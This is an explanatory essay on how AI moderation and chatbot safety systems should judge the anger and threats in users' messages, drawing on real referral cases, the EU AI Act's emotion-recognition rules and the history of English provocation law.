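# Whose standard of reasonable emotion an AI should apply when judging users

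## When AI systems judge how upset a person may be

Many online services use AI to read what people write and pick out messages that call for a response, such as a warning, a refusal, the removal of a post, a helpline number or a report to the police. Many of the hard cases come from people who are angry, frightened or in despair. The designers of such a system have to decide how much anger, fear or distress is acceptable in the circumstances, even if they never write it down. Criminal courts have faced much the same question for centuries. When an accused person has killed in a rage or struck out in fear, jurors compare him with a "reasonable person", an imagined person whose likely response is the standard for judging his.

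In an invented example, a tenant moves out of her flat and her landlord keeps the whole deposit. When she objects, he mocks her in his reply. At two in the morning she types, in capitals, that she could kill him and that she has never been so angry. Her message contains no name, weapon or plan.

Suppose she posts it on a public forum for renters. The forum's moderation system has to leave the post up, hide it, or remove it and perhaps suspend her account. If it removes what was only venting, she loses replies from people who got their own deposits back, when she badly wants to hear from them. If it leaves up a real threat and the landlord sees it, he has good reason to be afraid, and other angry renters may join in.

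She might type it to a general chatbot instead. Nobody else is reading, so the words alone cannot frighten anyone, but the chatbot's operator must still decide how it should answer her and whether anyone outside the conversation should be told. The chatbot can sympathise and help her write a letter demanding the deposit, ask whether she means it, refuse to go on, or pass the conversation to staff who may call the police. A needless refusal denies her the help she came for, and a needless report can bring officers to her door, but if a real threat is missed, the landlord could be killed.

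Or she types it into the message box of an online dispute service, where she has an open claim for the deposit and the landlord's mocking letter is already on file. The system has to pass her message on, ask her to rewrite it, or mark her as abusive and suspend the claim. Suspending the claim over words that the landlord's letter provoked would leave him with the money. But if the message contains a serious threat, passing it on would expose him and the caseworker to it, and would probably damage her case too.

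The system can make two kinds of error, and both have harmed people. It can act on a harmless message, which is a false alarm, or fail to act on a dangerous or abusive one, which is a miss.

Police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl after her school's surveillance software flagged an offensive joke in an online chat with classmates. According to her mother's account in Fortune (2025), she was interrogated, strip-searched and held overnight in a jail cell. Her friends had been teasing her about her tanned complexion and calling her "Mexican". WPLN reported that when one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Her mother called the words wrong and stupid but said the context showed that they were not a threat. Read after the teasing, the message looks much more like a child's bad comeback than the threat of mass killing it appears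 to be on its own.

The worst known miss happened after automated systems had correctly flagged the user. In June 2025 the systems of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for what a lawsuit later called "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account. It considered alerting the police but decided against it, according to AP's *Family sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI over school shooting in Canada* (2026), and Van Rootselaar got round the ban with a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of an imminent attack, according to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*. It has also said that it would have reported the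 account to the police under its revised guidelines, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town. By OpenAI's own later standard, the mistake was in the decision about referral, which means passing a user's case to someone outside the service.

The case nearest to the tenant's comes from Florida. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a woman allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. Monitoring software flagged the messages, a human team at Anthropic reviewed and reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a "diary". Court records list a felony charge under a Florida statute on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. Anthropic's privacy policy permits such disclosure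 where the company believes in good faith that it is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm. Unlike the tenant's message, hers mentioned a target and a weapon. Even so, her arrest does not establish whether Anthropic helped to stop a shooting or reported private writing that she would not have acted on.

### From a score to an action

Such systems usually start by turning text into a score. A classifier is a program that has learned from many examples that people have labelled as, say, "threat" or "no threat". Given a new message, it produces a number, often between 0 and 1, for how strongly the message resembles the labelled threats. A language model can do the same job from written instructions. It receives the service's policy along with the message and returns a judgment on whether the message breaks the policy.

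The system then applies a threshold, the score above which it acts. Suppose the tenant's message scores 0.7. If the threshold is 0.8, nothing happens, but if it is 0.6, the system sends her message to a reviewer or removes it from the forum, even though her words and mood are the same. A service can also set several thresholds, such as a low one for showing a helpline number and a much higher one for closing an account. Where to set each one depends on how harmful the two kinds of error are and how rare real threats are.

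Once a conversation crosses the threshold, a human may review it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) publicly describes the whole sequence at one company. OpenAI flags conversations using classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering), blocklists and other tools. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it to a closer investigation that uses structured criteria, or ban the user. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal against enforcement decisions.

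OpenAI says it includes human review because automated systems can pick up a signal of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. It also describes cases where each message looks harmless and the cause for worry appears only over a long conversation, or several. Its criteria for referral are flexible because someone planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the time. This flexibility puts people like the tenant at a disadvantage, since a reviewer cannot clear her merely because she named no weapon.

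In late October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically, without a human reviewer, if the user seems preoccupied with violence or with doing somebody serious harm, and that the company may pause the account after several such endings. Constantin (2026) also reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. It is hard to tell from that figure whether the company is strict or lenient without knowing how many flagged conversations its staff read and did not refer, and how many of the referrals concerned a real danger.

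Several people in this sequence help decide how angry a cheated tenant may be, though none of them has to answer that question explicitly. Raters, the people who label the training examples, do so each time they mark a furious message as a threat or as venting. The people who write the policy also contribute, as does whoever picks the threshold. The reviewer adds a personal sense of how people talk when someone has taken their money and laughed at them.

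### The reasonable person

Lawyers call the comparison all these people are making the reasonable person standard. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) is about how AI systems should behave, not how they should judge their users, but the legal idea is the same. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done under similar circumstances. This is not the average person, who in Rane's example sometimes takes the unreasonable risk of texting while driving. Counting how many people send murderous messages at two in the morning therefore would not settle whether the tenant's was acceptable, because common behavior can still fall below the standard.

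A test is objective when it depends on what an ordinary or reasonable person would have done, felt or believed, and subjective when it depends on what this particular person actually felt or believed. The classic example of an objective test is the English case of Vaughan v. Menlove (1837). A man built a haystack at the edge of his land and ignored his neighbour's repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. The man argued that he had not been intelligent enough to foresee this, which might have worked under a subjective test, but the court held him to what a reasonable person would have known, and he paid.

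For the tenant, the subjective questions are how angry she was, whether she meant what she typed, and whether she honestly believed that the landlord had cheated her. One objective question is whether an ordinary person in her position would have written something similar. Another is what a reasonable reader would take "I could kill him" to mean, which may differ from what she meant. The reader's understanding matters on a public forum, much as the other party's does in contract law. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), an American case that Rane discusses, the court held that a joking offer binds the person who made it if the other party could reasonably take it as serious.

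Provocation, the part of criminal law closest to her situation, combines a subjective test with an objective one. Unlike self-defence, which can lead to acquittal, it is only a partial defence. A killer who lost self-control for a reason the law accepts is guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. English courts developed provocation in the 16th and 17th centuries, when a murder conviction carried a mandatory death sentence and judges wanted a lesser offence for killings in hot blood. Under the version that applied in England from 1957 to 2010, jurors decided whether something said or done had in fact made the accused lose self-control (the subjective test) and whether it was enough to make a reasonable man do as the accused did (the objective test). Judges disagreed for decades about how much that reasonable man should resemble the accused. An online service can also treat anger as a reason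 for leniency without treating it as a full excuse, for example by giving a warning instead of a ban.

### How far the comparison with a jury goes

The comparison helps because jurors and the designers of these systems share a problem. They can't measure an emotion directly or simply take a person's word for how justified it was, so they need a standard that other people would recognise. Rane argues that such a standard mostly works. Few disputes reach court, which suggests that people usually agree on what is reasonable, and jurors bring a lifetime of experience to the question (Rane compares this, with some reservations, to a model's training data). Courts have also kept a long record of their attempts to apply such a standard, including the ones that judges later abandoned. That record includes shared prejudice, and Rane notes that a century or two ago people would have called it unreasonable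 for a woman to be a lawyer.

An AI judging how upset a person may be differs from a jury first in the evidence it has. A jury hears witnesses and arguments from two sides, each trying to expose the other's weak points, and in Rane's view the chance to challenge what counts as reasonable is central to the whole idea. The tenant's forum post has no witnesses or advocate. The amount of missing evidence depends on the service. The dispute service has the landlord's letter, the chatbot may have an hour of earlier conversation, and the forum may have only one line in capitals.

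Jurors in a provocation case also know that the accused has killed someone, and they decide how much to blame him. An AI system usually handles a message before anything has happened, and its operator largely wants to know whether something will. How blameworthy a person's anger is does not always match how dangerous they are. The tenant's rage may be entirely understandable while she is on her way to the landlord's house, and another user may fly into an absurd rage over a parking ticket and harm no one. Once a killing has occurred, the earlier decision to stay silent looks plainly wrong, as OpenAI's does now. American courts try to guard against this effect of hindsight when they review police use of force. Under Graham v. Connor (1989), which Rane cites, they judge the force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene.

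A mistaken jury verdict affects one defendant, who can appeal, but an AI service applies one rule to millions of people. If its raters mistook a certain way of talking for a threat, the system will tend to misread everyone who talks that way. Rane gives an example from wildlife protection, where AI models search aerial footage of African national parks for poachers. Farmers along the park borders often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock, and a system built in an American laboratory is unlikely to account for the difference between these farmers and poachers. Some legal scholars expect algorithms to solve this by fitting the threshold to each person's circumstances, but Rane is wary of letting algorithms decide guilt at all.

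A smaller difficulty is that a system that acts on scores needs a numerical threshold, however carefully its designers worded the policy behind it. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 25 miles an hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving too fast for the weather. The reasonable person is a standard, and courts have resisted turning standards of this sort into numbers. In McCullough v. State (1983), a Nevada trial judge told jurors that proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The state's supreme court reversed, calling the concept "inherently qualitative".

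Anyone who sets a standard for the tenant's message therefore has to make several decisions, and the later ones depend on the earlier. They must first decide whether to judge her anger, its strength, or only what she says she will do. Then they must choose whom to compare her with, who might be any adult, any tenant, or a tenant whose landlord has kept her money and mocked her for asking. If she has misread the landlord's letter, they must decide how much weight to give her own perception of it. Next they have to choose which people or language models will supply the judgments the standard is built on. Only then can they set a threshold, and they may need different ones for a public post, for a crisis or a possible call to the police, and for a complaint. All of these decisions also raise the questions of who should have the authority to make them and how the tenant can contest the result.

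## Deciding whether to judge the feeling, its strength or the conduct

Anyone comparing the tenant with a reasonable person first has to decide what to compare: how angry she is, whether she has good reason to be angry, or only what she wrote and who will read it. Depending on that choice, raters will look for "extreme hostility", "unjustified attacks" or "threats", and will mark different messages.

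Criminal law has never quite settled this either. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in "Two Conceptions of Emotion in Criminal Law" (1996) that the law contains two competing ideas of what an emotion is. On the mechanistic conception, an emotion is a thoughtless surge that pushes a person into acting. It excuses them to the extent that it takes away their control, so its strength matters most. On the evaluative conception, an emotion expresses a judgment about something the person cares about. Someone angry with her landlord, for example, believes he has wronged her. Such judgments can be right or wrong, so a court can ask whether the emotion was reasonable as well as how strong it was.

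Kahan's examples are Oklahoma appeal decisions about men who reacted violently to adultery. The judges used mechanistic language, such as "intensity of mental shock" and the "unseating of reason". But they also distinguished the "man of good character", who deserved sympathy, from the "rounder and libertine", who did not, though a libertine's shock may be just as intense. Kahan and Nussbaum concluded that the law's vocabulary is mechanistic but its decisions are evaluative. Jurors can grant leniency for an emotion they approve of without finding any particular loss of control, and can refuse it for one they disapprove of, however overwhelming the passion was.

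By the time of his 2011 essay, *Two Conceptions of Two Conceptions of Emotion in Criminal Law*, Kahan no longer thought the account was right, and he later came to doubt his reason for rejecting it. The distinction is still useful to someone designing a standard, who needs to know the options more than which one Oklahoma's judges had in mind.

A mechanistic judge would look at the tenant's capitals, the hour, and her own statement that she has never been so angry. In a provocation case this evidence would help her. A service screening for danger would probably hold it against her, because a person losing control seems more likely to do what she says she will do. The same estimate of her anger's strength could therefore reduce her blame and raise her risk score, so a designer who borrows the idea from criminal law has to decide whether to use it to assess blame or risk.

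An evaluative judge would consider whether the landlord had given the tenant good reason to be angry. Suppose she had left holes in the walls and a ruined kitchen, and the repairs cost more than the deposit. She might be just as furious and type the same words. The mechanistic judge would treat her as before, but the evaluative judge would have much less sympathy, though the landlord's mockery would still justify some anger.

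The evaluative view can make anger sound more deliberate than it is. Anger often outlasts the belief that started it. The tenant could read her contract, accept that the landlord was within his rights, and still be angry. This makes it harder to justify penalising her for a mistaken feeling than for conduct such as publicly accusing him of theft.

### Anger that fits and anger that helps

"Inappropriate" anger can mean anger that gets the facts wrong or anger that is bad to feel. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson separated these meanings in 2000, in a paper that Yao calls "now-canonical" while disputing part of it. An emotion is fitting when it represents its object accurately, which is a separate question from whether it is moral or wise to feel. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion does not fit because it is wrong to feel. A review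 of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions racist and sexist jokes. There may be a moral reason not to be amused by such a joke, but that does not make it unfunny.

A chatbot could easily make this mistake with the tenant. Lying awake in a rage over a deposit is probably bad for her, but that has no bearing on whether the landlord cheated her. If the chatbot moves from "this anger is hurting you" to "you have no reason to be so angry", it makes a claim about the landlord without evidence. A rating form can create the same confusion. If raters have to decide whether a message is "inappropriately angry", some will judge whether the facts justify the anger and others whether the message is rude, and nobody will be able to tell which question each rater answered.

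In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan grants for the sake of argument that anger generally makes things worse, but argues that it can still be apt. She begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr. Buckley did not deny that white Americans had treated Black Americans terribly, but he asked what Baldwin proposed to do about it and warned that white people would meet Black anger with violence. Srinivasan also imagines an unfaithful lover who tells his partner that getting angry will only make him cheat more. He may be right, but saying so gives his partner a second reason to be angry.

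On her account, anger is apt only if there has been a genuine moral violation and the angry person knows about it, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. Someone who stays furious for the rest of her life because a friend lied about enjoying a meal fails the last condition. If the landlord had no right to the money, the tenant meets the first three conditions, but it is less clear whether her anger is proportionate. Whether losing the deposit and being laughed at justifies the worst anger of her life depends partly on how much money it was and what she needed it for, and her message mentions neither. An evaluative judge therefore has to consider strength too, by comparing the tenant's anger with the wrong she suffered, while a mechanistic judge compares it with her power to control herself.

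Srinivasan thinks that apt anger is worth having even when it achieves nothing. She compares it to appreciating beauty, which is valuable beyond knowing that something is beautiful. Getting angry is also a way of calling on others to recognise a wrong. People who have to choose between apt anger and improving their situation suffer what she calls "affective injustice", and this happens most to people already stereotyped as violent or shrill. She is writing about victims of racism and sexism, and a lost deposit is a much smaller matter. Still, if the dispute service suspends angry claimants, the tenant faces a similar choice between saying how badly the landlord treated her and getting her money back.

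Someone who thinks that feelings matter only for what they lead to can reject the comparison with beauty and say that a person who fights injustice calmly lacks nothing. Srinivasan answers that the same scepticism would also undermine the value of truth and knowledge, but this will not convince a determined sceptic. A service does not have to settle the dispute, as long as it avoids treating "her anger will not help her" as if it meant "she has nothing to be angry about".

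An AI can also accept everything Srinivasan says about apt anger and still limit how people express it. She considers a version of this view, in which victims of injustice may feel angry but must not act angry, and finds it less generous than it sounds. For people who grew up around raised voices, raising their own is part of being angry, and they cannot retrain themselves on the spot. Srinivasan says violence is different because it is wrong whatever feeling comes with it.

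The tenant's message falls somewhere between shouting and violence. The capitals and the sentence about never having been so angry are much like shouting. But "I could kill him" may frighten the landlord if he reads it on the forum, and he has a right not to receive death threats even if he deserves her anger. The forum could hide the post and invite her to repost it without that sentence, leaving the capitals and the fury as they are. Requiring a calm tone would burden her far more than this small edit, without making the landlord any safer.

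### What a system can measure

To judge the tenant's feelings, a system would have to know what they are. It has the words of her message, their capitals and punctuation, and the time she sent them. It can estimate how angry the message would seem to a reader, because it learned from raters' impressions. *Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), an entry in a research competition on detecting emotion in text, explicitly instructs a language model to predict "perceived" emotion on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (high). The model receives two texts and the language of each, compares how strongly the speakers seem to feel an emotion such as anger, and then scores both.

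A model could match every one of the raters' scores and still be unable to tell whether a message scored 3 came from someone furious or from someone who always types that way. More capable models will not fix this by themselves, because the missing evidence is not in the message. A chatbot with months of the tenant's earlier conversations could compare the message with her usual tone, but the company would then be keeping a record of her moods.

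Scores are also hard to compare across languages. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) builds networks of how language models relate emotion concepts in English, Spanish, French and Mandarin Chinese, looks for clusters in them, and finds meaningful differences between the languages. These differences are not necessarily errors, since speakers of different languages may divide up their feelings differently. But they are a reason not to assume that a 3 for anger in Mandarin means the same as a 3 in Spanish. Pérez-Toro and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, found that language models' performance in classifying depression did not carry over equally from one language community to another, which is more worrying for crisis screening.

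Other papers point the same way. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports a mismatch between language models and human cultural norms about emotion. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) analyses emotion across cultures from the perspectives of both the person expressing it and the person interpreting it. In a moderation system, the interpretation comes largely from the raters, who often disagree with each other and may have grown up with different ideas from the tenant's about how an angry person talks. According to *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), models' emotional intelligence is split across perception, cognition and interaction, so a chatbot that correctly recognises the tenant's anger may still answer her badly.

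With voice and video, a system can detect a scowl or a raised voice fairly directly, but inferring anger from them is much less certain, because people also scowl when they concentrate and raise their voices on a bad phone line. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, sets out the difficulties of inferring emotion from facial movements. The review is too old to show how accurate current systems are, but its central objection was that faces and feelings are only loosely connected, and a better model of faces does not change that.

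### What EU law counts as emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, but its definition leaves out most of the systems that the tenant would meet. It covers AI systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, count keystrokes as biometric data but not written text, so the definition covers a system that infers the tenant's anger from the way she types but not one that infers it only from her words.

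A system that infers anger from the tone of a user's voice message also falls under the definition. A system that only detects a raised voice does not, unless someone uses the result to infer an emotion. Companies cannot avoid the rule by calling what they detect an "angry attitude" instead of anger.

The Act bans inferring emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, where the people being observed are in a weak position to object. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and also covers job and student applicants. The European Commission reads the exceptions for medical and safety reasons narrowly. It takes "safety" to mean protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count, and it considers a system that looks for burnout or depression among staff illegal.

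The ban therefore stops a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'. Systems that track customers' anger this way count as high-risk, which brings extra duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of software that detects anger in a caller's voice and passes the call to a human. According to the same draft, the Act does not specifically class language-based AI companions as high-risk, but some may be if they infer emotions from voice or video calls.

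Because the emotion ban excludes text, it would not prevent a European school from using the sort of software that flagged the 13-year-old's joke in Tennessee, as long as the software read only what pupils wrote. A camera that inferred from pupils' faces that they were angry would normally be illegal. The reasons the Act's preamble gives for caution also apply to writing. Emotion recognition has limited reliability, and the expression of emotion varies between cultures, between situations and even within one person.

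The Act is also unclear about whether its ban covers intentions, which matter more than emotions to anyone wondering whether the tenant means what she typed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the definition of emotion recognition includes both emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. One of the Commission's examples is a system inferring that a student is "furious and about to become violent", which combines a feeling with a prediction. The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions too.

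The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, none of which alters the definition of emotion recognition or the ban on its use at work and in schools. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk emotion recognition systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so a call centre that analyses its customers' voices does not have to meet them until then.

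Text analysis may still break data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the Budapest Bank case of 2022, in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data and did not rely on them being biometric. A regulator could apply similar reasoning to a company that scores its customers' emails for anger.

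### Choosing what to punish

Acting against very strong feeling would penalise the wrong people, though it would be the simplest rule because it needs only an intensity score and works the same way on every message. Those who have suffered the worst wrongs will often write the angriest messages, and people from expressive families or cultures will get high scores without being any angrier than their neighbours. The rule also misses calm threats. "He leaves for work at seven and walks through the car park alone" contains no anger, but it is more alarming than anything the tenant wrote. Anyone who learns how the rule works can avoid it by not typing in capitals.

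A service might instead act only against anger that does not fit the situation. This seems fairer to the tenant, but the service would have to know what the landlord did, decide whether it was wrong, and judge how much anger it deserved. *Haters gonna hate* (Bertram, 2019) notes that judging whether anger is apt requires an independent theory of morality. In a deposit dispute, housing law supplies much of that theory, and the dispute service has the case file, while the forum has only the tenant's side of the story. If two people are equally furious about a court ruling on abortion, one because it went too far and the other because it did not go far enough, moderators would have to decide whether the ruling was just before deciding whose post to remove.

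This rule can punish the tenant for honestly misreading her contract and excuse a real death threat because the person who made it had been badly wronged. The Oklahoma cases show another danger, that people find anger more reasonable in someone they consider respectable.

A rule against conduct, such as threats or abuse aimed at a particular person, requires less information. The service has to establish what the tenant wrote, whom it concerned, who was likely to read it and what those readers would take it to mean, but not how angry she was or whether the landlord deserved it. The most obvious failure is taking words too literally, as happened to the girl in Tennessee. The rule can also miss someone who is planning violence but never mentions a target, and it does little for a person in despair who has threatened nobody and needs help.

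Even so, conduct is the best basis for penalties, because it is what harms other people and is easiest for a service to check. The feeling and its strength can still affect what happens next. If the dispute service can see that the landlord mocked the tenant, it has a good reason to ask her to rewrite her message instead of suspending her claim. Signs of strong distress are a reason to offer help, since offering it by mistake usually does little harm, but a poor reason to punish anyone. In a private chat with a chatbot, the tenant's words cannot frighten anyone, so they matter mainly as evidence of what she might do.

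A rule that judges only conduct still requires someone to decide whether "I could kill him" is a threat. A friend who has heard the user say the same about parking inspectors would not take it seriously, but the landlord she is talking about might well call the police.

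## Choosing the person to compare with, and what provocation law tried

A moderator deciding whether the tenant's "I could kill him" goes too far needs someone to compare her with. That could be any adult on the forum, a renter who has just lost a deposit, or the tenant herself on a calmer night. The choice of reference person, the version of the reasonable person that a service uses, can decide the outcome before anyone has read the message closely. English judges went through five versions of the provocation test before Parliament abolished it, and a moderation policy could easily repeat most of their mistakes.

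### A list of excuses, then a man with no history

By the late 17th century, judges had a list of provocations that could reduce a killing in anger from murder to manslaughter: seeing a friend or relative attacked, suffering an insulting assault such as a box on the ears, seeing an Englishman unlawfully imprisoned, or catching another man committing adultery with one's wife. The case note *Regina v Smith (Morgan James)* (2000) records that Lord Hoffmann, a judge who later helped to loosen the test, traced the defence to gentlemen who carried lethal weapons and whose code of honour required them to avenge an insult at once.

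With a list, everyone can know in advance what counts, and two judges will usually apply it in the same way. But this list contained only the injuries that mattered most to men of that class, and it included hardly any verbal cruelty. As late as 1946 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the country, held that words alone could not reduce murder to manslaughter, except perhaps in the most extreme circumstances. This history comes from *Uriah Woods (Appellant) v The State (Respondent) No 2 (Trinidad and Tobago)* (2026), a judgment of the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Jersey and several Commonwealth countries. Under the old rule, the landlord's mocking letter would not have counted as provocation.

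The reasonable man was a late addition to provocation law. In 1869 a judge told jurors to look for something that might make an ordinary, reasonably minded man lose his self-control, and the comparison gradually became a fixed part of the test. But this man had no particular traits or past. In Bedder v DPP (1954), an 18-year-old who was sexually impotent had tried and failed to have sex with a prostitute. She humiliated him verbally and physically, and he fatally stabbed her. The trial judge told the jury that an impotent man could rely on provocation only if it would have led an ordinary person to do the same. The House of Lords upheld his murder conviction and death sentence.

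The jurors had to compare Bedder with a man who wasn't impotent, whom taunts about impotence would barely have insulted. In *Compassion without Respect* (2001), the legal philosophers Gardner and Macklem argue that because words did not count as provocation in 1954, the court had to decide whether a man already angered by taunts deserved extra allowance once the physical provocation came, and that the judges were right to refuse it. On their reading, the fault lay in the rule about words. Parliament changed that rule in the Homicide Act 1957, which let words count as provocation and left the comparison with a reasonable man to the jury.

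A system that scores one message at a time is liable to repeat the error in Bedder. The software that flagged the Tennessee schoolgirl's joke, for example, in effect compared her with a child nobody had teased.

### How much of the defendant to include

The defendant in DPP v Camplin (1978) was a 15-year-old boy who killed a middle-aged man with a chapati pan. He said the man had raped him and then laughed at him. The trial judge, following Bedder, told the jury to imagine a reasonable man in his place, not a reasonable boy. The House of Lords disagreed. Lord Diplock wrote that it would be wrong to demand "old heads upon young shoulders", and he proposed a direction for future juries that treated two questions differently.

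Jurors had to assess the gravity of the provocation, meaning how serious the insult or wrong was for the defendant. In doing so, they could give the reasonable man any of the defendant's characteristics that made the insult worse. They also had to decide how much self-control to expect of a person facing provocation that serious. For this standard, the reasonable man had the defendant's age and sex but otherwise an ordinary person's temper.

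Individualising means giving the reference person some of the traits or history of the person on trial, and it can be uncomfortable. In R v Morhall, a man killed a companion who had nagged him about his addiction to glue-sniffing. The Court of Appeal thought a glue-sniffing reasonable man was a contradiction, but the House of Lords held that jurors should consider the addiction, even though it was discreditable, because the taunts were about it. Lord Goff added that the same would apply to a convicted rapist taunted about his crime.

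Lord Diplock had not clearly explained why age could lower the standard of self-control when other things could not. Over the next two decades, the Court of Appeal began to take mental characteristics into account as well, including the abnormal personality of a 17-year-old girl who had stabbed a violent older man. The Privy Council disagreed with this approach in Luc Thiet Thuan v The Queen, an appeal from Hong Kong. It held that brain damage that made a man lose his temper at small provocations should not affect how much self-control jurors expected of him.

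The defendant in R v Smith (Morgan), decided in 2000, was an alcoholic with medical evidence of depression. He believed that James McCullagh, an old drinking partner and also an alcoholic, had stolen the carpentry tools he needed for his living. One night, as McCullagh kept denying it, Smith stabbed him to death with a kitchen knife. According to the Law Gazette's *R v Smith (Morgan)* (2000), the trial judge told the jury that the depression could affect how grave the provocation was but could not excuse the loss of self-control. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that this was too strict and that jurors could take the depression into account in deciding how much self-control to expect. Lord Hoffmann said that jurors could set the standard for a particular case themselves, so long as they did not let a man rely on his own violent disposition.

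That left very little of the reasonable man standard. In *Regina v Rowland* (2003), the Court of Appeal allowed an appeal because of the defendant's clinical depression and said the reasonable man was best left "lurking in the statutory undergrowth". Two juries could now be right to set different standards on the same facts.

Gardner and Macklem doubt that anyone could draw Lord Hoffmann's line between an illness and a violent disposition. They argue that self-control is like honesty, in that a person who never exercises it does not have it. So a man who gets an allowance because he cannot control his temper is also a bad-tempered man, who is supposed to get none. They also point out that if a low capacity for restraint lowers the standard, a high capacity ought to raise it. A forum that followed Smith consistently would judge a normally placid tenant more harshly than a hot-tempered person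 who typed the same words.

Five years later, nine judges of the Privy Council heard *Attorney General for Jersey v. Holley* (2005) to settle the question. Dennis Holley, a chronic alcoholic, had killed his girlfriend with an axe after she told him she had just had sex with another man and, by his account, said he hadn't "got the guts". The majority returned to a uniform standard. If she had taunted him about his drinking, his alcoholism could have made the taunt graver, but it could not reduce the restraint jurors expected of him. The judges accepted that some defendants could not meet this standard. English courts do not normally have to follow the Privy Council over the House of Lords, but the Court of Appeal followed *Holley*, as a bulletin for London defence lawyers reported (LCCSA's *R v James : R v Karimi*, 2006).

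The majority decided mainly on constitutional grounds. They called the flexible rule in Smith one model that a legislature could adopt, but held that Parliament had chosen a uniform standard in 1957 and that judges could not change it. Holley is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a uniform standard is fairer. Lords Bingham and Hoffmann, dissenting, thought the uniform standard plainly unfair in some cases. They described a 22-year-old with a mental age of about nine who had killed a man after sexual attacks, and said that holding him to an ordinary adult's restraint would require more than he was capable of. The majority answered that diminished responsibility, a separate partial defence for people with an abnormality of mind, existed for such cases.

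### The present English test

The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews English law, reports in *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) that Parliament replaced provocation with a defence called loss of control from October 2010, mostly on advice the Commission had given in 2004. Section 54 of the Act, *Partial defence to murder* (2009), sets three conditions: the killing resulted from a loss of self-control, that loss had a "qualifying trigger", and someone of the same age and sex, with "a normal degree of tolerance and self-restraint" and in the defendant's circumstances, might have reacted similarly. Those circumstances exclude anything that matters only because it reduces the defendant's general capacity for tolerance or restraint, so Parliament in effect wrote the rule from Holley into the statute.

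"Tolerance" is a separate requirement from self-restraint. A man who keeps his temper at work, in traffic and with his children might pass as having normal self-restraint, but he would not have normal tolerance if he flew into a rage whenever a Black neighbour spoke to him.

Section 55 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 defines the triggers as fear of serious violence from the victim, or something done or said that was extremely grave and gave the defendant a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged. Since the grievance must be justifiable, jurors judge the reason for the anger as well as its force, much as in Kahan and Nussbaum's evaluative view. If the defendant incited the wrong in order to have an excuse for violence, he cannot rely on it. A lost deposit would fall far short of this standard, as it should, because the standard is for killings. A forum deciding between a warning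 and a suspension can accept much smaller grievances.

Under the Act, courts must also disregard sexual infidelity as a trigger. The Irish Times' *New trial ordered in 'loss of control' murder case* (2012) describes a joint Court of Appeal hearing for three men who had killed their wives. One of them, Jon-Jacques Clinton, said his wife had told him about several affairs and taunted him about his thoughts of suicide. The court held that infidelity could count where it was integral to the facts as a whole and was one of several causes of the loss of control, as LCCSA's *R v (1) Clinton (2) Parker (3) Evans* (2012) summarises it. Clinton got a new trial and the other two appeals failed. Vera Baird, who had been Solicitor General when Parliament passed the Act, called the ruling a "totemic setback for campaigning women".

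The judges had a point, since a taunt about suicide may mean something different in the middle of a confession of adultery. But Clinton shows how hard it is to ban one reason for anger while telling people to consider all the circumstances. If a service tells its raters to make no allowance for jealousy but shows them the whole conversation, it should expect them to consider jealousy anyway, as context.

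The test may change again. In June 2026 the Law Commission proposed splitting murder into two degrees and replacing the manslaughter verdict with "murder with a partial defence" for people who meant to kill. Critics think "manslaughter" understates an intentional killing, according to the Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026). Partial defences would no longer apply to someone who meant only to cause serious injury, because a judge could already choose that person's sentence. The proposals would not alter the comparison with a person of normal tolerance, but the Commission plans to consult on the defences themselves in summer 2027, including how they treat victims of abuse who kill their abusers. It plans to publish its final report in 2028 (Law Commission, *Law of homicide*, 2026).

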